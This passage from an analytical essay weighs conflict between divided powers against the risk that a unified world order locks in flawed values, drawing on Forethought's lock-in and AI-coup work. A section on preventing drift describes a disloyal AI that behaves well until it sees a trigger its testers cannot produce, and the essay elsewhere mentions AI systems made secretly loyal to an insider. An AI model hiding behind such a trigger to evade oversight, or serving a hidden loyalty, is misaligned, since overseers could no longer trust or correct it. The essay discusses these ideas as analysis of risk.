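The first part is A's share and the second is the size of the product. Extra arms increase A's share but leave less to divide. When both powers spend *x*, a little more spending by A gains it *m*(1 − *x*)/(2*x*) per unit through the larger share, and loses it 1/2 per unit through the smaller product. A stops where the two are equal, which gives

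*x* = *m* / (1 + *m*)

At *m* = 1, each power spends half of everything on arms. At *m* = 0.25 it spends 20%, and at *m* = 0.05 about 5%. With *n* equal powers, the fraction becomes

*x* = *m*(*n* − 1) / [1 + *m*(*n* − 1)]

so ten powers spend 31% even when *m* is only 0.05. A power in a group of ten keeps just a tenth of anything extra that it produces, so it has little reason to produce instead of arming.

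These figures depend on the extreme assumption that nobody securely owns anything. Each power's whole output goes into a shared pool, which is divided according to arms alone. Real states keep most of what they produce without having to fight for it every year.

To allow for this, suppose each power is certain to keep a share *s* of its own output, and only the rest goes into the pot. The same reasoning gives *x* = *k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* = *m*(*n* − 1)(1 − *s*) / [1 + *s*(*n* − 1)]. The table compares the original model with one in which 90% of output is secure.

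| Decisiveness (*m*) | Two powers, nothing secure | Ten powers, nothing secure | Two powers, 90% secure | Ten powers, 90% secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 69% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 31% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Conflict waste depends heavily on how much ownership is secure. In a fairly decisive contest, ten powers waste 90% of the total value if all of it is contested, but only 9% if a tenth of it is. The model can therefore produce almost any level of waste, depending mainly on how easily one power could take what another already holds.

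Distant powers can't readily contest each other's output, so *n* should be the number of rivals within reach rather than the total number of powers. In a universe with a million powers, *n* might be only five or ten.

### What Earth's record suggests

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) showing that world military spending was about $2.4 trillion in 2023. That was a little over 2% of world output. The share can be far higher in a major war. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly two-fifths of its output on the war, and Britain about half.

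If nothing were secure, spending of 2% would imply a two-power contest with *m* of about 0.02, in which doubling one's arms barely changes the result. That seems unlike war between neighbouring countries. Modern states probably regard most of what they own as fairly safe instead.

Military budgets leave out what wars destroy. In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton (2023) estimated that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war from 1960 to 2008. If that ratio still held in 2023, war would add less than one percentage point to military spending's share of world output, bringing the total to around 3%.

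Their method starts with battle deaths, which are among the few costs that researchers have counted for most wars. They value each life at 150 times income per person in the victim's country, because people's choices about dangerous jobs and safer products imply roughly that figure. In a country with an average income of $10,000, a life counts as $1.5 million. (This makes a death in a rich country count for more than one in a poor country, which they acknowledge some readers will find objectionable.)

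Coe and Dalton then multiply the value of the battle deaths to cover everything else, including disease, injuries, ruined buildings and lost trade. The multiplier comes from the only four full estimates they could find. Two cover the United States in Afghanistan and in Iraq, and two cover Iran and Iraq in their war of the 1980s. All three countries had unusually well-equipped armies for their level of income, so their losses of equipment and other resources were probably high relative to their deaths. Coe and Dalton therefore treat the totals as upper limits for other wars. They measure the cost of arming by official military spending, which is a lower limit because it leaves out, for example, the work that conscripts would otherwise have done.

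Some wartime spending would not have happened without the war. Coe and Dalton therefore calculate the totals twice, once counting all military spending as arming and once counting part of it as a cost of war. In the second calculation, if a country was fighting for its existence, they count its entire military budget as a cost of the war. Their choices consistently favour a high figure for war, so their ranking is fairly convincing for the period they studied.

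But the period includes no world war or nuclear war. If every year carried a 0.5% chance of a war that would halve world output for ten years, the average cost would be 2.5% of output a year, more than the world spent on its armed forces in 2023. Yet there would be a 78% chance of no such war in the 49 years from 1960 to 2008.

Even an accurate figure for Earth might not apply to star systems, because military spending is a share of each year's output, while conflict waste is a share of a stock that nobody can replace. If a power keeps a reserve of fuel for deterrence and never burns it, the fuel remains available. The power loses little by the delay, provided it eventually feels safe enough to use the fuel for something else.

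Larger powers might also spend a smaller share of their resources on defence. If only borders need guarding, a power that doubles the radius of its territory has four times the border but eight times the contents, so the share it spends on defence halves. This wouldn't help if every star needed its own defences. On Earth, the prospect of losing each other's goods and customers helps restrain countries from going to war, but civilisations in different galaxies would have little to trade except information.

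### Attack and defence between the stars

In a 2018 Nautilus article, the philosopher Phil Torres argued that settled space would be violent. Colonists on different worlds would diverge, slowly through natural selection and much faster by redesigning their own bodies and minds. Their languages and ideologies would also drift apart. Eventually some might doubt whether their neighbours were conscious, and so whether it mattered if they suffered.

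People who can't understand each other have trouble trusting each other. One side builds defences, the other suspects they are part of a planned attack, and both end up heavily armed even though neither wanted a war. Political theorists call this the *security dilemma*.

On Earth, a government can break the spiral by punishing whoever attacks first, but Torres doubts that a government could do this in space. The planet Gliese 581 d is 20.4 light-years away, so a distress call would take two decades to reach Earth, and a police ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80 years to get there. Deterrence might fail too, since a victim with a vast number of possible enemies may not know whom to punish. A power that doubts deterrence will protect it then has a reason to strike first.

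If Torres is right about government, though, a unified order can't prevent much of the waste either, unless the rules its settlers bring are enough to keep them from fighting.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney is similarly gloomy in his book *Dark Skies*. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) lists six dangers that Deudney sees in expansion within the Solar System. Colonies would create new occasions for war. The technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Settlers might abandon restraints on dangerous technologies, fall under totalitarian rule, or evolve into something alien to the people they left behind. Hazardous technologies developed during expansion could also bring unforeseen dangers.

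Gottlieb, a philosopher, takes some of Deudney's fears about settling space seriously, but asks how much worse it would be than staying on Earth. Many of the changes Deudney fears, such as radical modification of the human body, could happen on Earth anyway. An asteroid defence operating from many places could reach more targets, and reach them sooner, than one operating only from Earth, so it might prevent more accidental impacts than it enables deliberate ones.

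In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković (2019) argues that interstellar warfare barely makes sense. An attacker must carry everything across light-years, while the defenders already have a whole system's resources, know the area, and can concentrate their forces where they choose. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attacker came for. The attacker could also go elsewhere, since even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would still be undefended.

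He is similarly doubtful about weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much energy as more than 3,000 Suns would release if their entire mass were converted. Even with that much energy available, the process would take tens of millions of years, giving the victims time to prepare.

Torres and Ćirković are partly talking about different things. Ćirković's argument about logistics is strong against conquest, but a frightened power may only want to destroy its neighbour, which could take far fewer resources. A one-tonne projectile at 99% of the speed of light carries about 5.5 × 10^20 joules, the energy of 130,000 megatons of TNT and dozens of times the yield of all today's nuclear weapons. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than two millionths of a second, so a civilisation that used most of its star's light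 could launch millions of these projectiles.

Distance gives the defenders some warning, because light from the launch arrives before the projectile. If the projectile travels at 99% of the speed of light, a target ten light-years away that saw the launch would have 37 days, and one a thousand light-years away would have ten years. At 99.9% of the speed of light, the target ten light-years away would have less than four days. A planet can't dodge, but a habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second will be about 300,000 kilometres from its expected position ten years later, which might save it from a projectile that can't steer. Habitats scattered through a system would also be much harder to wipe out than a few planets, and the survivors could retaliate.

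Such a war could kill enormous numbers of people and still waste very little of the endowment. If it left a system empty for ten thousand years before others resettled it, and the system's star shines for ten billion years, a millionth of the star's output would go unused. This way of counting treats the dead as replaceable, which many people would reject. Powers would permanently lose a large share of resources only if they used up stars as fuel for the fighting or made whole regions unusable for billions of years.

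Ćirković's point about undefended stars also holds only while some resources remain unclaimed. He suggests that an aggressor in a full galaxy would look for unclaimed resources in nearby galaxies, but the reachable universe is finite and might eventually fill up. A power could then grow only by taking from its neighbours, and his case would have to rest on the defenders' advantage alone.

He also thinks that future beings would have less appetite for war. Aggression and territorial behaviour come from natural selection, and a society of digital minds could lack them. But Fearon's explanations for war don't depend on aggressive instincts. Two calm powers can still fight because one is growing and can't commit to keeping a promise. And if competition at the frontier favours some colonists over others, as Hanson expects, selection would continue even after biology stopped mattering.

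Ćirković seems more likely to be right about conquest. It's much harder to say who is right about destruction, because the answer depends on weapons and sensors that don't exist. A strong defence also doesn't guarantee a cheap peace. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extended Fearon's model of arming and found conditions in which more offensive advantage leads to better outcomes, although theorists usually assume that it makes the world more dangerous.

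### Losing everything

Suppose a divided order has a 10% chance of destroying everything and otherwise wastes 5% of its resources. On average it keeps 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them, so the expected loss from conflict is 14.5%. If a unified order would avoid all of this loss without using any resources to do so, and a flawed lock-in would be as bad as extinction, then including the risk of destruction raises the break-even probability of a flawed lock-in from 5% to 14.5%.

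But a unified order might not remove all of the risk. If it still had a 4% chance of destroying everything, perhaps through civil war or an accident, the break-even probability would be about 11%.

An ordinary war seems unlikely to kill everyone in a civilisation spread across many stars. Gottlieb points out that distance makes a disaster in one settlement less likely to reach the others. He allows for exceptions, such as a nearby supernova. An unaligned artificial general intelligence that struck Earth would probably strike the colonies as well, and some far-fetched technology might trigger *vacuum decay*.

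Vacuum decay could happen if empty space isn't in its most stable state. A sufficiently violent event could then tip a small region into a more stable state, and the change would spread in all directions at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Torres worries that a suicidal cult might do this on purpose with a particle accelerator. Ćirković dismisses the premise, since physicists lack the complete theory they would need to tell whether space is unstable in this way.

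If such a weapon were possible, having many independent powers would make things worse. If there were a million, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of ever using it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9.5%. Diversity normally protects a civilisation against losing everything, but here the most reckless power could bring disaster on all the others. The expansion of space would limit the damage somewhat, because a bubble that started late enough in an outlying galaxy would never reach much of the endowment.

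Long periods have the same effect as large numbers. Ćirković mentions a test under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. That is traditionally the risk of an asteroid impact that would wipe out humanity, about one in a hundred million per year. A constant risk of that size is tiny on a human timescale, but over a billion years it would make destruction practically certain. To keep the total risk below 10% over that period, the average yearly risk would have to be around one in ten billion.

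So a divided order can be safe in the long run only if its yearly risk falls to almost nothing. Jebari and Adler think unification could lower the risk that far, at least on Earth. They cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century, and calculate that the same risk in every century would add up to 84% over a thousand years. They argue that theories of international relations give good reason to expect a *world system of governance*, meaning global institutions that can settle disputes and prevent states from competing for security.

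Such a system would make nuclear war between great powers less likely and remove much of the pressure to develop weapons faster than is safe. The Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, for example, accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Governments that trusted each other would also find it easier to cooperate against pandemics, and could move money from their armed forces to reducing other risks. Jebari and Adler don't put a number on the total reduction in danger, which they call "difficult to predict".

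The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether a world government would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. He argues that the United States already has a reason to protect its own people, who are about 4% of humanity, so a world government's interest in preventing extinction would be only around 20 times as strong. Jebari and Adler reply that the risk would fall mainly because states that no longer had to fear each other would stop doing many of the things that create it, not because a world government would care more about preventing extinction.

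That reply seems right, but it concerns only the next few centuries on one planet. A system that kept the peace on Earth could be a loose union of states, and it wouldn't have to govern settlements in space. One version they discuss is Deudney's proposal for joint control over weapons of mass destruction, which they note would be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. Independent colonies would end that condition. The evidence therefore supports unity, or something close to it, during the dangerous period before large-scale space settlement. It bears much less on whether the galaxies would need a single ruler afterwards.

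### Threats that nobody carries out

Conflict can change who controls the future without destroying anything. Wei Dai, whose two-galaxy contest estimated the losses from a race, also devised a game to illustrate this. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one can win. A is fairly tolerant and values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0.

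A moves first and has three options. It can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster, it can surrender, or it can pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B will press the button if it gets the chance, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A therefore expects only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. A would get 1.8 from pressing the button and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. B gets the whole prize, and nothing burns because nobody presses the button.

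A loses because it cares what happens if it doesn't win. If it valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button instead of surrendering. Conflict waste in this game is zero, but the future that remains is worse. A future that rewards threats could be largely controlled by powers that don't mind risking everyone's destruction, and threats could also spoil trade between powers with different values.

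The result also depends on who moves first. Suppose B has the button first and the preferences stay the same. If B passed, A would pass as well, since an even chance of either victory is worth 2.5 to A. B would then get 1.5, less than the 1.8 it gets by pressing, so B presses the button and there is a 40% chance of disaster. Both would have been better off with a lottery that gave B a 65% chance of winning and A a 35% chance, but B would have had to trust A to honour the result.

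## How likely is a unified order to fix flawed values?

Three things have to happen before a unified order fixes flawed values over everything within reach. It has to hold flawed values in the first place, it has to become able to preserve them, and it has to fail to correct them in time. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then

*p* = *a* × *b* × *c*

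Suppose the founders have an 80% chance of starting with a serious flaw, a 90% chance of becoming able to preserve it, and a 20% chance of never correcting it. Then *p* is about 14%. These numbers are only illustrative, but *a* is probably high, because past societies rarely noticed their own worst moral mistakes and the founders of a unified order will probably have blind spots too. So *p* depends heavily on whether the founders or their successors can still change their minds.

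### Storing a set of values

The most detailed study of the second step is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and ask whether someone could then build an institution that pursues the same goal for millions or even trillions of years.

Rulers have always struggled to pass on exactly what they wanted. Writing helped, but a text covers only the questions its writers thought of. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented long after they died. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a *whole-brain emulation* (a working digital copy of a person's brain) or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up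 the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The stored goal could be almost anything. An institution might exist to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, protect reverence for one religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

Digital storage can also keep the information intact. If an institution keeps several copies and uses the version found in most of them, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

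The same method works for calculations. The institution can break a long calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on only the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each part grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many machines per part as one with a million.

This assumes that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart. Then only a global disaster or deliberate action could erase them all.

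Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a permanent collapse. Over a million years, that risk, if constant, would add up to about a 63% chance. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants. Machines that run on nuclear power could survive a few years without sunlight, and biological pandemics wouldn't harm them.

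### Preventing drift

Error correction protects stored data, but an AI that acts in the world also has to learn. If its goals are intertwined with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, learning might change them. The concepts in its goals could also shift, as when a rule about "persons" might need a new interpretation once digital minds exist.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to limit this drift. An AI that does routine work can frequently return to a tested state. For a difficult case, the institution can start a fresh copy of its original judge, which has had no chance to drift, and tell the copy only what it needs to know.

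The briefing might influence the verdict, so the institution could start many copies, give each one the facts in a different order, and let them discuss the case. Strong disagreement would suggest that the verdict depends on the order of the facts.

A research AI can't reset every day, because it needs time to understand its subject. Copies that have spent less time on the subject could approve each of its results. They might miss subtle mistakes but could still block anything catastrophic. Other AIs could examine the research AI's internal workings, or test it in simulations it can't tell from reality.

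Such tests could miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw a signal the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody had managed to factor. The institution would need to watch for such signals and supervise the AI closely whenever one appeared.

A majority vote among many AIs can remove most random drift, but it won't help if they all find the same argument persuasive. To prevent this, an institution would have to keep the argument away from its judges. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether to avoid any dilemma its founders hadn't considered.

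These methods can prevent learning as easily as corruption. An institution that resets its judges whenever they doubt its principles will also erase their discovery that a principle is wrong. (The methods could be a moral disaster in themselves if the AIs are conscious and resetting harms them.)

### Keeping rivals down

Even if an institution's values are perfectly stable, they won't last if someone else can overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore consider a *dominant institution*, which starts with uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Loyal AI systems could do all its essential work, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. People could threaten it only by taking harmful action against it, and it would have the resources to watch them.

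By one estimate, renting eight chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Running a watcher on them around the clock would therefore cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued for ten years, the same computing power would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year.

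They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone this closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or escaping into unclaimed space. It might not need to censor ideas, because an unhappy population couldn't do much against forces that never change sides.

Colonies too far away to send difficult cases home would need to bring their own judges. If two colonies met and disagreed, they could use a procedure both had brought unchanged from home.

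Some colonies might drift anyway. If 20 billion galaxies each had a one-in-a-billion chance of drifting, about 20 would. Almost the entire endowment would still have the original flaw.

### How strong the case is

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storage and about suppressing rivals are solid. They are less sure that people can give AI the right goals and prevent drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every possible source of change.

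They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no alien civilisation interferes, and that their arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% probability that it is feasible.

Both figures concern only whether well-resourced people who wanted such a society could build one, not how likely lock-in is to happen. The study supports a high value of *b* for an order that had enough power and wanted to keep its values, but it doesn't estimate how many unified orders would want to keep them.

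The case also depends on solving the *alignment problem*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A dominant institution could solve an easier version instead, because it could ban better but less trustworthy systems. Its own AI could then be slow and expensive, and wouldn't have to be smarter than people. If people never solve even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, which could also be a flawed unified order.

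### What used to bring regimes down

Past regimes changed or collapsed for reasons that might not apply in future. The table lists the main ones that Finnveden and colleagues discuss.

| Source of change | How it worked in the past | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | Unification, unless aliens arrive |
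| Succession | The leaders who followed Stalin and Mao relaxed their rule | Life extension, or AI rulers that don't age |
| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Running out of important things to invent, or a very large lead over any challenger |
| Rebellion | Soldiers joined coups or allowed them to succeed | Loyal AI forces and overwhelming power |

Unification directly removes only one source of change, foreign intervention, but it makes the others easier to remove. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then started rearming after a US fleet arrived in 1853. A world government could suppress an unwelcome technology without facing any foreign military threat.

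It isn't clear how much past change came from succession. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging. Bryan Caplan, whose 5% estimate for global totalitarianism appeared earlier, thinks succession matters far more, at least in totalitarian regimes.

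### A world without outside examples

Caplan's evidence comes from his chapter "The totalitarian threat" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). He argues that Soviet and Chinese communism could have continued, but changed course because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Party rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

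Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and allowed some criticism of Stalin, which demoralised loyal communists. Gorbachev later lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan thinks new leaders so often moderated their policies mainly because richer and happier countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves. A regime could avoid this influence by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would fall behind unless it had no freer rivals.

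Stagnation might even make a totalitarian world government safer. A ruler who forbids all change doesn't have to work out which changes are dangerous.

Division wouldn't help much if every power were totalitarian. Caplan points to Orwell's *1984*, where three such states fight forever and none shows the others' people a better way to live. He thinks having more countries would be more dangerous for tyrants, since any one might liberalise and make the others look bad. If each country had an independent 5% chance of liberalising in a century, the chance that at least one did would be about 14% with three countries and over 99% with a hundred.

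He worries less about telescreens and other surveillance than about ways to find secret doubters inside the ruling party, because he thinks the old regimes already controlled their populations well enough. A government might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of power, or extend the leader's life so that succession rarely came up.

The historical evidence is thin. Caplan counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because the collapses were closely connected. A world government couldn't remove every point of comparison, since people might remember a freer past or notice that one province worked better than another. His argument covers poverty and terror, which visitors notice, but not moral mistakes that every country shares.

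### Who would end up in charge?

How a unified order forms affects who runs it. A negotiated federation, a conqueror, a country that outgrows all others and a small group that seizes power would probably differ in their flaws and in their willingness to correct them.

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. The European Union has moved perhaps halfway to regional government without conquest, and other regions might copy it. Large unions could then merge. He thinks problems that seem too big for any one country, such as climate change, could speed this up.

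Because many groups would have to agree to a federation's rules, no faction could easily write its own ideology into the charter, and parties who distrusted each other would want safeguards. But bargaining protects only those who can take part in it, so animals and digital minds might get nothing. A federation could also deteriorate after it forms. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could provide the excuse, because movements that demand great sacrifices to prevent a disaster make totalitarianism more likely.

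Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from global totalitarianism better than a divided world does. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and that no free countries would be left outside it as a safety valve.

Someone might also create a world government around the development of AGI. Forethought has compared projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies and an international coalition, and has considered voting rules that could make a US-led coalition work. Countries outside the project might have little say in what it became.

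Conquest selects for military strength and a willingness to use it. This doesn't always favour tyrants, as the result of the Second World War shows. But a conqueror has shown that it will impose its will by force, and it would have enemies everywhere, so it would have reasons to suppress dissent. MacAskill lists many rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

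A country might instead become dominant without fighting. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (Forethought, 2025). If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one's relative lead stays the same. But advanced AI might make growth accelerate as an economy gets larger, in which case a small lead could expand quickly.

Suppose one economy starts at 1.2 and another at 1, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. By the time the first reaches 100, the second has reached only about 5.7. The first economy started 20% larger than the second and is now nearly 18 times as large.

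The calculation assumes that the follower can't copy the leader's technology. MacAskill expects an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others. Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that anyone could keep a breakthrough secret long enough to take over. So they disagree partly about whether ideas would spread faster than the lead could grow.

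This route favors whoever is ahead at the right moment, largely regardless of their values. A country with strong courts and a free press might keep them after it became dominant. MacAskill suggests that the American founders could turn out to have shaped the very distant future if the United States reached superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions around its constitutional values. But even a democratic country might not give the rest of the world a vote.

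*Thoughts on AGI and World Government*, a 2026 Forethought note, suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. The people running it would have gained their positions by building AI quickly, and might have no experience of governing and no mandate to do it.

Seizure of power by a small group looks worst. The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about this danger. In the past, someone planning a coup needed the help of many people, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI soldiers and officials might obey without hesitation. A head of state could have AI systems built to be loyal only to him, or an insider at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to herself.

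MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Once in power, they would not need to justify themselves to anyone and could avoid ever hearing an opposing view. A dictator might still reflect carefully or give up power, so even a global dictatorship would not be certain to lock in flawed values.

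An unlikely but bad route to unification can account for much of *p*. Suppose nine in ten unified orders are federations, which have an 80% chance of a serious flaw and, if flawed, a 10% chance of never correcting it. The other one in ten is a dictatorship, which is certain to be flawed and has a 90% chance of staying so. If both kinds of order can preserve their values, *p* is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 16%, and more than half of that comes from the dictatorships. In this example, preventing a seizure of power would lower *p* more than making every federation flawless.

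### Would it correct the flaw?

A unified order that could freeze its values might decide not to. Finnveden and colleagues think it is possible that almost nobody would choose an institution they couldn't change if they changed their minds. An institution could also become more stable gradually, so that people could prevent disasters first and think for centuries before settling anything more important.

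It's also possible that careful thinkers would eventually reach similar conclusions wherever they began. This might happen if there are moral facts to discover. Many flawed values would then survive only in institutions that refused to examine certain questions.

People in power often have a reason to stop changing, though, because staying in power helps them protect whatever they value. MacAskill points out that leaving values open to change might even seem reckless, because it risks handing society to fascists later.

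He also describes how short-term control could become permanent, a process he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. A government might secure its position for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. It wouldn't need the technology for permanent control at the start.

How well this works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If each period is twice as long as the one before, the government has to succeed 27 times to stay in power for a billion years. With a 95% chance of success each time, it has about a 25% chance of succeeding all 27 times. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with each period, its overall chance is about 90%.

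Even if nobody abolished elections, they could stop correcting mistakes. Today, each generation disagrees with its parents about something. After AGI, most new minds will probably be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and parents might be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could create a population that sincerely supports him. A well-meaning society could also give every new citizen its best current moral beliefs, and so lose the people who would have noticed the errors in those beliefs.

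Adults might also lock in their own beliefs. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure could push others to make themselves permanently hostile to whatever their community condemned.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), observes that societies without lock-in keep getting new chances to choose it, while a society that chooses it for even a few years might never get out. This suggests that most civilisations will eventually become locked in, though not necessarily to something bad.

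Suppose a flawed order has a 0.1% chance each century of making its flaw permanent, and a 0.3% chance of recognising the flaw and fixing it for good. Over a million years, one or the other will almost certainly happen. The chance that the flaw becomes permanent is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. It would still be 25% if both chances were ten times smaller. More time to reflect therefore helps only if it makes correction more likely relative to permanent error.

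This process could continue after ships depart if settlers carried instructions to accept amendments sent by radio from home. Ignoring the expansion of space, a message sent a century after a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light would catch it about 10,000 years into its flight. An order could therefore leave some questions open for a long time and still correct most of its colonies. But anyone who captured the transmitter could also use it to corrupt those colonies.

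### Doubts about lasting control

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls lock-in a weak point in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove many sources of change, including ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor everything. Even the desire for improvement might fade once little was left to improve. But he thinks competition between societies might continue despite the technology, because they could still attack or threaten each other.

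He considers three long-run possibilities. Governments might lock in whatever they chose, competition might fill the galaxy with hard-working and aggressive beings, or people might deliberately protect real freedom and unpredictability. He treats the three as equally likely only as an illustration.

His doubt applies mainly to a divided world. A unified order has no rivals by definition, so competition could prevent lock-in only by preventing unification or breaking it up later. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for aliens, but they cite models suggesting that we won't see any for billions of years. A flawed order could do most of its damage before then.

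Robin Hanson also doubts that lasting control would come easily. In a 2022 reply to MacAskill, he argued that making rulers immortal wouldn't be enough to keep their values stable. This is a fair objection to relying on life extension, since living people change their minds. It is weaker against an institution that can restart its original judges.

Many longtermists hope for a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity resolves its moral questions before it colonizes the universe. Hanson also warns that an authority strong enough to limit competition during such a period could itself cause values to converge and become hard to change, which makes unification look more dangerous.

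Internal competition might reduce this danger. A commenter in *Singleton*, an online discussion of world government, pointed out that regular elections could preserve competition without war. Another replied that parties might keep competing while new political systems became much harder to try. For example, a world democracy might never allow an experiment with *futarchy*, in which betting markets help choose policies.

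This kind of stagnation may be more likely than tyranny. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the law professor Ilya Somin ranks the dangers of world government from most to least likely as reduced diversity, the lack of anywhere to escape to, and global despotism. A federation that regulated every region the same way could oppress no one and still miss better ways of living.

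### Published estimates

Few people have estimated these probabilities. The table below shows what each estimate covers. All five of Caplan's figures are for a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and then lasts for at least a thousand.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5% | Lasting global totalitarianism | None |
| Caplan | 0.1% | Lasting global totalitarianism | The number of countries doesn't fall |
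| Caplan | 25% | Lasting global totalitarianism | The number of countries falls to one |
| Caplan | 3% | Lasting global totalitarianism | Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose |
| Caplan | 10% | Lasting global totalitarianism | The same screening exists under extensive government regulation |
| Finnveden and colleagues | More likely than not, with 20% as a cautious minimum | A trillion-year stable society is feasible | AGI exists and aliens don't interfere |

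80,000 Hours calls stable totalitarianism a "tall order", because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. A unified order that turned bad would already dominate much of the world and have no outside competitors.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third. Variance measures uncertainty by how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

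For example, suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, which gives a variance of 0.25. If an event this century changes the chance of the good outcome to either 80% or 20%, the variance falls to 0.16, a reduction of 36%. An estimate like MacAskill's is therefore compatible with plenty of uncertainty after the event, and we can't infer from it whether the event will be good or bad.

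Caplan's 25% is the closest estimate to *p* because it is conditional on there being only one country. Like his 5%, it needs to be adjusted for milder flaws and for regimes that don't last.

His figures are also hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the chapter that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If a single world country has a 25% chance of producing lasting totalitarianism, and the overall chance is 5%, then the chance of a single country can't be more than 20%. But if "likely" means at least 50% and a world government means a single country, the overall figure should be at least 12.5%. His figures could still be consistent if he expects most world governments to be loose unions whose member countries continue to exist.

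## How much would be lost if the fixed values were flawed?

A world government that banned chess forever would lock in a flaw, but few people would accept an interstellar war to prevent the ban. A government that filled the galaxies with slaves might be worse than the war. Judging the risk therefore requires both the probability of a flawed lock-in and *r*, the value that remains after one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have made the fullest case that *r* could be close to zero, even in a future that looks pleasant to the people living in it.

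### A scale for futures

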